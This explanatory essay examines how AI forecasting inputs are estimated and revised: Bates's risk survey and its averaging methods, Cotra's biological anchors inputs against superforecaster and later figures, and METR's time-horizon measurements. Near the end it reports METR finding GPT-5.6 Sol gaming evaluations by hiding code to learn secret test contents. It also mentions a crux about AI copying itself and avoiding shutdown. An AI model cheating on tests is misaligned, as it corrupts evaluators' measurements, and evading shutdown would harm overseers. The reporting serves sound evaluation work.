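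Bates's main analysis used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied in 2018 to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. For each of 5,000 Monte Carlo samples, he drew one response at random to each of the six questions and multiplied them together. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. His headline figure was 1.6%.

The results bunch near zero because high answers can't make up for a low one. If one step gets 10%, the product can't exceed 10% even if every other step is certain. Four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% have a product of 1.3%.

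### Three averages of the same estimates

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. To combine n estimates, average the logarithms of their odds and convert back:

$$\ln G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \quad\Rightarrow\quad G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{G}{1+G}$$

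Suppose three people give probabilities of 0.1%, 10% and 50%. Their odds are about 0.001, 0.111 and 1. The geometric mean of these odds is the cube root of their product, about 0.048, which converts to a probability of 4.6%. The median is 10% and the arithmetic mean is 20%. If the lowest estimate drops to 0.01%, the probability from the geometric mean of odds falls to 2.2%, while the median stays at 10% and the arithmetic mean stays at about 20%.

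There are decent reasons to pool opinions with the geometric mean of odds. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor that depends on the strength of the evidence. If everyone agrees on that factor, the geometric mean of their odds changes by the same factor, so the group gets the same answer whether it pools before or after seeing the evidence. The arithmetic mean of probabilities lacks this property. Pooling odds also gives consistent answers for an event and its opposite. If two people estimate 1% and 99%, the geometric mean of their probabilities is about 10% for the event and about 10% for its opposite, which don't add up to 100%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 50% for each.

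However, Bates described his 5,000 results as worlds we might be living in, and that calls for a different average. If world i has probability wᵢ and a risk of pᵢ, the overall risk is

$$P = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

which is an arithmetic mean. For Bates's simulations it is 9.65%. One reader pointed out that the results gave a 7.6% chance of a world with more than 35% risk. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7% to the total, so the total can't be 1.6%. This objection is decisive if the simulations represent possible worlds. Bates still preferred the geometric mean, though only weakly, and said the shape of the distribution mattered more than any average.

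The choice of average also accounts for most of the apparent fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. The 18.7% multiplies six geometric means of odds, one for each question. When a reader asked for the product of the arithmetic means, Bates got 9.74%, almost the same as the 9.65% from the simulation. This is what the mathematics predicts, since

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \operatorname{cov}(X,Y)$$

and drawing each answer separately makes the covariance zero. Replacing point values with distributions therefore left the mean where it was. It did move the median, which for the simulations is just under 3%.

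In the interactive model, widening the uncertainty around Carlsmith's values lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely changes. The fall in the median depends on how the modeller words the steps. The model's builders noted that if the steps are instead things that must all go right for humanity to survive, more uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival and so raises the median risk.

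In the Fermi paradox, the spread affects the answer directly because the question is how likely it is that there are no other civilisations. If a coin toss decided between ten billion civilisations and none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of finding none. With AI, the quantity being estimated is already a probability, and the expected loss depends on its mean.

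The spread also helps in deciding whether to find out more before acting. Suppose one funder is sure that the risk is 10%, while a second thinks there is a 90% chance that it is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 91%. Both put the overall risk at 10%, but only the second would pay much for research that shows which case is true. Bates similarly advised funders to support more work on whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, and he found that answers about disempowerment were especially useful for telling the two apart.

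### Whose uncertainty the survey measured

The spread of answers across 42 people doesn't measure how uncertain each person was. Someone who answers 50% may think the outcome is a coin toss, or may think that alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and not know which. Bates's form accepted only single numbers, so his data can't distinguish these two views. Some respondents told him their real views had two peaks.

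Mixing answers from different people causes a second problem. A reader imagined one forecaster who gives 10% at all six steps and another who gives 99%. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives one in a million and about 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If a computer instead picks each step's answer at random from either forecaster, the mean drops to 2.6%, and most of the combinations match neither forecaster's views.

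Bates replied that most of the correlations between his respondents' answers were weak. He then multiplied each person's own answers together, which preserves any correlation. This raised the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3% and the arithmetic mean from 9.65% to 17.3%. He thought errors of this size were tolerable when the estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten or more. But the arithmetic mean moved from well below the Future Fund's 15% to above it, which matters in a contest about whether the fund should revise that number. Keeping each person's answers together also doesn't account for links between the steps themselves. For instance, if AGI turned out to be a copy of a human brain, that might change both when it arrives and how hard it is to align. Bates acknowledged that his method fails when such links are strong.

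The respondents' expertise is also doubtful. They chose to take part, and the experts among them were self-described. Another reader cited a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, in which the lowest answer was 1.9%, above Bates's headline figure of 1.6%. Bates answered that nearly all of his own respondents had also given more than 1.6% when asked directly, so a lack of expertise did not explain his low figure. As a check, he ran the method on adjusted values from Carlsmith and his reviewers, and the results again leaned towards low risk, though less strongly.

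A reader suggested the most damaging test, which was to remove the extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% at each step, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. A handful of people had been responsible for most of the result. The data cleaning also affected extreme answers. A probability of 0% or 100% has no usable odds, so Bates changed those answers to 1% and 99%, but he left a reported 99.9% alone. Someone who wrote 99.9% therefore counts as more certain than someone who wrote 100%.

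### Eleven sets of values and one model

When Bates first searched for models of AI risk with a probability at each step, he found eleven sets of values, from Carlsmith and ten reviewers, all using Carlsmith's chain. In a second essay, from 2023, he argued that people who discuss AI risk spend too much effort on values and too little on structural uncertainty (doubt about the form of the model). Better estimates in a shared list don't help if the model combines them wrongly.

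Carlsmith's chain doesn't model whether a catastrophe happens before it can be prevented. To show how much the model's form could matter, Bates gave the steps durations as well as probabilities, so that the outcome depends on whether an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe or a complete solution to alignment comes first. He drew the dates from his survey and fixed the step probabilities at their means, so that only the new form could affect the answer. The risk from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

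This is because the median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so in a model built on the medians the solution always arrives too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first, and a model that samples the dates includes their view.

The figure itself deserves little trust, because Bates treated alignment as a single event that removes the risk completely, which he admitted is probably wrong. Some of the missing risk had also moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war. Other changes to the model's structure would raise the estimate. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had argued that catastrophe is the default and that several things must go right to prevent it, but he gave no probabilities that Bates could have used. Still, the example shows that a list can omit a relevant parameter. Someone who collected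 values only for Carlsmith's six parameters would never have asked for the expected date of a solution to alignment.

### Eight weeks of discussion

If forecasters disagree only because they haven't heard each other's reasons, an editor could resolve a disputed entry by getting them to talk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives some evidence on this. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 AI-risk sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts read, made forecasts and argued with each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

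The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that five-point drop came from persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle an entry through discussion, although a study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed can't show how often discussion works in general.

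New evidence may not settle the disagreement soon. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change their minds, usually ones that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

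Merging the two final medians into one entry would give 10% using the arithmetic mean or 1.7% using the geometric mean of odds, and either figure would hide the split between the two camps. The entry would also need to include the study's definition of existential catastrophe, which is stricter than Carlsmith's. It requires extinction, or a collapse in population or economic output that lasts at least a million years. A future in which AI systems hold all the power and billions of people live on comfortably would not count, although Carlsmith's chain might include it.

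The groups were much closer on other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

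## The inputs of the biological anchors forecast, estimated twice

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, was the most influential model in the early 2020s of when advanced AI would arrive. It estimates when someone could afford the computation to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Two years later, forecasters in a tournament estimated quantities close to several of her inputs. Those inputs therefore have two sets of estimates, some of which are now old enough to check against what happened.

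### What the input sheet asks for

The model compares the computation TAI needs with the computation a developer can pay for. Nobody knows how much TAI needs, so Cotra made six guesses based on biology, called anchors. Three start from the computing power of the human brain and differ in how long a stretch of work the system has to learn from. The others use the computation in one human lifetime, the computation in all of evolution, and the amount of information in the genome. She gave the most weight, 30%, to a brain-sized system with a medium stretch of work, and reserved 10% for the chance that none of the six is enough.

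The other inputs describe growth from 2025. Leaving out some limits, the probability that the computation is affordable t years later is

$$P(t)=\Pr\left[\,R\cdot 2^{-t/h}\;\le\; S_0\,2^{t/d}\cdot E_0\,2^{t/p}\right]$$

R is the uncertain amount of computation needed at the start, and better algorithms halve this requirement every h years. S₀ is the cost of the most expensive training run in 2025, and that cost doubles every d years. E₀ is the number of FLOP a dollar buys in 2025, and the price of computation halves every p years.

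Cotra's sheet caps computing power at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar and spending on a single training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Algorithmic progress can reduce the compute requirement by at most a factor of 100 for some anchors and 100,000 for others.

### The tournament's answers in Cotra's cells

The Forecasting Research Institute organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar worked with the institute on *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which matches three of the tournament's questions to five of Cotra's inputs. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these three questions.

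| Input | Cotra, 2020 | XPT median | XPT range, slow to fast progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4×10¹⁷ | 7×10¹⁷ | 3.6×10¹⁷ to 1.5×10¹⁸ |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 7.5 to 2.6 |
| Costliest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $10 million to $70 million |
| Years for that cost to double | 2 | 8.4 | 11.2 to 6.7 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 3.4 to 1.5 |

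The two sheets are easy to confuse because the XPT figures sit in a copy of Cotra's spreadsheet and keep her weights for the anchors. One version with Cotra's own price and spending figures, by contrast, weights all six anchors equally and assumes no algorithmic progress. This version is probably a template for readers to fill in, and copying it unchanged would give a forecast that Cotra never made.

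Cotra's own value for the doubling time of spending is also in some doubt. Hadshar lists it as 2.5 years, and Cotra, who reviewed the comparison, agreed that this number could serve for every year from 2025. The 2 in the table matches the reasoning in her report, where spending grows from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, which she calls a doubling time of about two years. The exact figure is 2.26. Over those 15 years, a doubling time of 2 years gives $181 billion and one of 2.5 years gives $64 billion, so neither rounded value reproduces the $100 billion.

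None of the tournament's questions exactly matched an input in Cotra's sheet. The hardware question was about the retail price of a widely used processor at its release, while Cotra wanted the price that a large AI company pays, which she thought was two or three times lower. The starting values in the XPT column are for 2024, and hers are for 2025. Hadshar calculated growth rates by drawing a line between the medians for 2024 and 2050, while Cotra's rates run to 2100. The match is worst for algorithms, where the question covered progress on one image-classification task up to 2030 and the sheet applies the answer to TAI for 75 years.

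Some of the tournament's answers also relied on outdated data. Hadshar quotes one team's admission that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty hardware prices. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article cited in the question's description, and so predicted future prices worse than those already available. The resulting forecast became an input to a model, but the final table does not show this problem.

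The gap in spending had a different cause. Most of the lower forecasts applied a modest multiplier to the cost of current training runs, which one team thought had stayed at around $10 million for years. Cotra based her forecast on what companies could pay. The largest technology firms held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and could borrow against market values near $1 trillion, and the Manhattan and Apollo projects had each cost over 1% of a year's American GDP. For the years up to 2025, she also relied on OpenAI's 2018 study of compute growth, whose rate later turned out to be too fast.

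### From 2050 to 2090

Ten years of growth turn the difference in spending into a much larger one:

$$\$1\text{ billion}\times 2^{10/2}=\$32\text{ billion},\qquad \$35\text{ million}\times 2^{10/8.4}\approx\$80\text{ million}$$

Cotra's estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run is 29 times the superforecasters' at the start of the forecast and 400 times theirs at the end. With the 2.5-year doubling time, Cotra's final figure would be $16 billion, still 200 times theirs.

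Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for the computation needed and replaced only the five inputs in the table. The probability that the computation is affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and by 2100 from 78% to 60%. From this she derives a median date for TAI of about 2090, compared with Cotra's 2020 median of 2050. The date is about 2065 if every input is at the fast end of its range, and after 2100 if every input is at the slow end. Hadshar treats these dates as a 90% interval, but the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction, so the real interval should be narrower.

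The doubling time of spending made the most difference. At first the two sheets grow at similar rates. Multiplying the yearly gains from spending, prices and algorithms gives a factor of 2.3 to 2.6 for Cotra's values and 2.0 for the superforecasters'. But almost two-thirds of the superforecasters' growth comes from algorithms, and the sheet limits how far algorithms can improve. If the requirement halves every 1.6 years, it reaches a hundredfold limit in less than 11 years and a 100,000-fold limit in less than 27. After that, growth comes only from spending and prices, which together give a factor of 1.3 a year, compared with 1.9 in Cotra's sheet. This probably also explains why the output hardly changed when Hadshar slowed the superforecasters' algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.7, to imitate an adjustment that Cotra had made.

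The superforecasters themselves did not believe the 2090 date. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model gives about 35% when run on their inputs. (The survey defined TAI as a year in which world output exceeds any earlier year's by more than 15%.) Presumably they rejected some other part of her model. Their views weren't fully consistent either, since they gave a lower probability, 3%, to the same kind of growth by 2100.

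### What the inputs look like now

The superforecasters' figure of $35 million for the costliest training run was out of date almost at once. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares it with Epoch AI's estimate of $60 million for 2023. By early 2025, GPT-4.5 had been trained for about $400 million, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in a comment on Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). That is 40% of Cotra's $1 billion and 11 times the superforecasters' figure. It also exceeds what they expected for 2050, since $35 million doubling every 8.4 years comes to only about $300 million by then. The definition matters here too, because the same comment puts OpenAI's total spending on computation in 2024 at $7 billion, and scoring the forecasts against that number would make Cotra's look far too low.

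Both sheets' estimates of how much computation a dollar buys were too low. In 2022 Cotra raised her figure from 4×10¹⁷ to 3.8×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Her reasons were that a newer chip did two to three times as much computation per dollar, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers now got about half of a chip's theoretical speed out of it instead of a third. Together these corrections would raise the figure by a factor of 6 to 13.5, and she raised it by a factor of 9.5. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was higher still, so the superforecasters were more accurate than Cotra's 2020 figure but less accurate than her 2022 figure. Hadshar scores the superforecasters against the 2022 figure, although the 46% in her comparison of outputs comes from the 2020 report.

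The size of the largest run is its cost multiplied by the FLOP per dollar. For 2025, Cotra's 2020 sheet gives 4×10²⁶ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5×10²⁶ for Grok 4, released that year. This was partly luck, because her cost was too high and her FLOP per dollar too low, and the two errors offset each other. The superforecasters' sheet gives 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP for 2025 and doesn't reach the size of Grok 4 until 2037.

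The growth rates are harder to score because they describe the years from 2025 on, and most of the evidence is from before then. Using Epoch AI's data, Crox estimates that hardware becomes 35–60% more cost-effective each year, so its price halves every 1.5 to 2.3 years. That is a little faster than Cotra's 2.5 years and much faster than the superforecasters' 4.1. He estimates that spending grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. Cotra expected spending to double quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, so this doesn't yet refute her later doubling time of two years. But a doubling time of 8.4 years would require spending growth to slow abruptly and stay slow.

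Cotra's least accurate input was algorithmic progress. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) judges that her inputs for spending and hardware prices were close. But she assumed that algorithms would become only about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated that they become about three times as efficient every year. Her main source had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved every 16 months. She expected slower progress towards TAI than on a narrow task with a clear benchmark, so she lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. The source's original figure would have been closer. According to Alexander, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

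The superforecasters' 1.6 years was more accurate than Cotra's figure, though still too slow. It is the only input on which they expected faster growth than she did. Hadshar's second comparison gives the same forecasts in orders of magnitude per year, and there their range of 0.09 to 0.2 is below Epoch AI's default range of 0.21 to 0.65.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. She had also called her hardware price estimates the "most likely to be knowably mistaken", but her halving time for those prices has held up fairly well. Warnings like these belong in a registry, though they don't reliably predict which estimates will turn out wrong.

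Alexander expresses the forecast's overall error in terms of effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. He writes that Cotra expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year and that it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. The 3.6 is doubtful, because earlier in the essay he gives the same number as the measured growth of physical computation alone, and Cotra's own inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to between 2.3 and 2.6.

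The Forecasting Research Institute's published scoring of the tournament, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, helps only a little. It covers 38 of the 172 questions and gives no results for computing prices or the cost of training runs. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts in the field 24.6%. That fits the pattern in the input sheet, where the superforecasters expected too little. Individual forecasters also did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. For spending on training runs, such a rule would have done far better than a modest multiplier on current costs. But accuracy on the near-term questions barely correlated with people's views on long-term risks, so a good score for 2024 is weak evidence about whose rates to trust for 2060.

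### Cotra's revision and a later rerun

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% probability of TAI by 2030 and 60% by 2050. The most important reason was that she lowered the bar for transformative AI from a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does to one that could automate most AI research, which she thought would quickly lead to the rest. This reduced the computation needed, so the change in her median came mainly from R and hardly at all from the growth rates that the tournament had re-estimated. She even became slightly more doubtful about a billion-dollar training run by 2025.

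In the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a reader asked whether Cotra still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, since newer data pointed to a doubling time of about one year. The reader was right to question this input, which turned out to be the least accurate in the forecast. But the objection stayed in the comment thread, where someone using the spreadsheet would not see it.

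Crox reran the model's successor, published by Tom Davidson in 2023, which adds the effect of AI on AI research. It originally predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040. Crox made two changes, and the first, using Epoch AI's growth rates, moved the date to late 2034 on its own. The second was to assume that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ effective FLOP to 2×10³². That change alone moved the date to 2032. Both together gave late 2028, and the average over his scenarios was 2030. Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers, but it also depends on the 2.5% assumption, which Crox admits is hard to support with evidence.

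Sources disagree about what went wrong with the forecast. Alexander thinks the anchors mattered little, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out and a model with only the most plausible one gives almost the same answer. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the computation needed for AGI was the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Crox's figures partly support the critic, since changing the requirement moved the date more than changing the growth rates did. But the requirement's effect also depends on those rates. An error of four orders of magnitude shifts the date by about ten years if effective compute grows 2.4 times a year, but by only about four years if it grows 10.7 times. Nobody can measure R to settle the matter, and the later models that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes as taking their requirement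 from the biological anchors inherit the same uncertainty.

### Correcting an old sheet

Cotra's spreadsheet still contains a halving time for algorithms that nobody defends any more, but updating a single value can do harm, so an editor who revises one of these inputs has to reconsider the others as well. If an editor had replaced only the FLOP per dollar with Cotra's better figure from 2022 and left the cost of the largest run at $1 billion, the sheet would have predicted a largest run of 3.8×10²⁷ FLOP for 2025. That is more than seven times the size of Grok 4, whereas the uncorrected sheet was nearly right. If the editor changed only the algorithmic rate, to a factor of three a year, algorithms would reach the sheet's limit of a hundredfold improvement in little more than four years and then stop improving, which the editor surely would not intend.

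Overwriting the 2020 values would also destroy the evidence of how accurate they were. We can say that Cotra's spending figure was 2.5 times too high, or that her adjustment to the algorithmic rate made it less accurate, only because the original values are still there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent institutions systematically compare the predictions of models like this one with what happens, which they can't do if the sheet's owner has replaced old values without keeping a record.

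It is better to keep the old sheet unchanged under its date and publish a complete new one, with a link from the old to the new and a reason for every change. Hadshar's comparison does part of this. It gives Cotra's 2020 and 2022 figures for FLOP per dollar in adjacent cells, so a reader can see that the number changed by almost a factor of ten and look up why. For the other inputs, it gives only one value for Cotra, and the reader has to work out which year it is from.

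## Measured inputs that are revised: METR's time horizons and Epoch's growth rates

Most of the inputs in Cotra's sheet were estimates of things nobody had measured. Other inputs to AI forecasts come from repeated measurement, and their values change whenever someone tests a new system or improves the test. The best known is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published time horizons since March 2025. It has since changed its tasks, software and statistical methods, so the same AI system can have several published values.

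### From task results to a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

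Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. It fits a curve to the results:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, and METR fits h and β separately for each AI system. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for t gives the time horizon at any other success rate:

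$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the predicted success rate is 82% for one-hour tasks, 50% for 12-hour tasks and 40% for 24-hour tasks. The 80% time horizon is 71 minutes. These values are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

The 12 hours in a 12-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI can work alone, as one of the method's developers explained in a note for METR (2026). AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The figure also doesn't imply a 50% chance of success on every 12-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new values, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed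 results on the rest.

The definition also depends on whose time counts. Kwa and colleagues had contractors make some real fixes from METR's own software projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. If that ratio held everywhere, a 12-hour task on METR's scale would take someone who knew the project between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. AI performance matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so an employer who reads "12 hours" as a day and a half of work for an experienced employee will expect too much.

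### From time horizons to a doubling time

To measure growth, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date D and fits a straight line:

$$\log_2 h = a + bD,\qquad \text{doubling time}=\frac{1}{b}$$

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, or one every 6.3 months. A line fitted to all the leading models gives a doubling time of 207 days, or 6.8 months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

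Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of this line more than any single model's value. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. A set with unusually easy tasks raises every model's time horizon but leaves the slope about the same. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies a similar method to another benchmark, provides some evidence for this. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, and GPT-4 about 24 minutes, roughly six times METR's. But its doubling time of 4.8 months is close to METR's for recent years.

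A straight line also treats every doubling as an equal step, which may be wrong. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used a flexible curve instead of METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicts results on held-out tasks better than METR's does.

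They do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result makes it harder to interpret. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the flat stretch in 2023, at about 4 minutes. By December 2024, OpenAI's o1 was past the stretch, at 40 minutes (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Some of the fast growth in that period may therefore have occurred because the tasks in that stretch are about equally hard for AI.

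### New tasks and a corrected mistake

The original paper has also been revised. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* first appeared in March 2025. The current version adds "Software" to the title and includes o3, which METR did not test until April. The 110-minute result did not exist in March, so the March version is the wrong source for it.

In January, METR (2026) replaced the task set with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or an AI could easily cheat on them. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had successfully completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR also changed its testing software, which had only a small effect.

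The changes lowered the original GPT-4's time horizon from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320 minutes. Between the original GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times in the first version and 6.5 times in the new one. The systems and their release dates were the same, so this part of the faster growth comes entirely from the new measurements. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulties, which means it is now measuring a slightly different quantity.

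| Models included | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The 197-day figure in the first row combines old results for models from before 2023, which METR did not retest, with new results for later models. It differs from the paper's 207 days because the two calculations use different sets of models.

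The choice of window matters much more than the change of tasks. Version 1.1 gives growth of both 3.6 and 17 times a year, and a forecaster could reasonably cite either. The 89-day doubling time comes from the shortest period, and METR gives no interval for it. People also became interested in the period since 2024 because growth already looked faster then, so the fit probably exaggerates the speed-up. The 131-day doubling time seems the best default because it has an interval, which includes WeirdML's 4.8 months (about 146 days).

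METR then found a statistical mistake. A penalty on steep slopes in its fitting program had made every model's curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so their time horizons came out too high. METR corrected this on 3 March 2026 and explained later that month that the correction had cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Earlier models' time horizons changed less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month's progress at the 89-day rate, so the correction matters more for quoting a model's time horizon than for extending the trend. Still, the January doubling times predate the correction and are probably slightly too short.

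The same note reports how other reasonable choices would change the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected time horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of this drop came from removing a few long research tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. Allowing for errors in the task lengths gave 7 hours 38 minutes, though with great uncertainty. METR found that only 80% of its estimated lengths were within a factor of four of the true length, and the estimates for the longest tasks are the most likely to be too high.

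When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's actual results were worse. The fitted curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there make its slope shallower and move the 50% point towards longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. A model's time horizon can therefore change because of results on tasks far shorter than the horizon itself.

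All of these alternatives lie within METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower end, or almost four doublings. Lee also quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". An entry that records only "12 hours" leaves out this uncertainty.

### Above 16 hours

Within weeks of the January release, METR was running out of hard tasks. Its progress report (METR, 2026) describes the new set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already succeeded at most of the tasks. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it could only report a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, gives the interval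 as 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added a notice to its page saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

If a forecaster enters a lower bound of 16 hours as exactly 16, the model's result is probably too low. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which studies how AI coding agents affect the software business, instead omits every model above 16 hours when it fits its trend lines. That rule excludes Mythos Preview because it scored above the cutoff but would keep a later model that scored 11 hours, so the fitted growth will also tend to be too slow. Statistical methods for censored data, where a value is known only to exceed some limit, would use the lower bound without inventing an exact value.

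In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR (2026) calculated its time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
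| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest value is 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. The rules also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does when it must follow the instructions, so its tendency to break them lowers its score. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so this rule can underestimate its ability. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating should avoid that problem, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

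METR did not consider any of the three values robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. In August 2026 METR's page had no value for the model, in line with its policy of publishing only estimates it can stand behind. A registry should list the three values separately, since their average would be meaningless. It should also include the scoring rule in each definition and record that METR declined to endorse any of the values.

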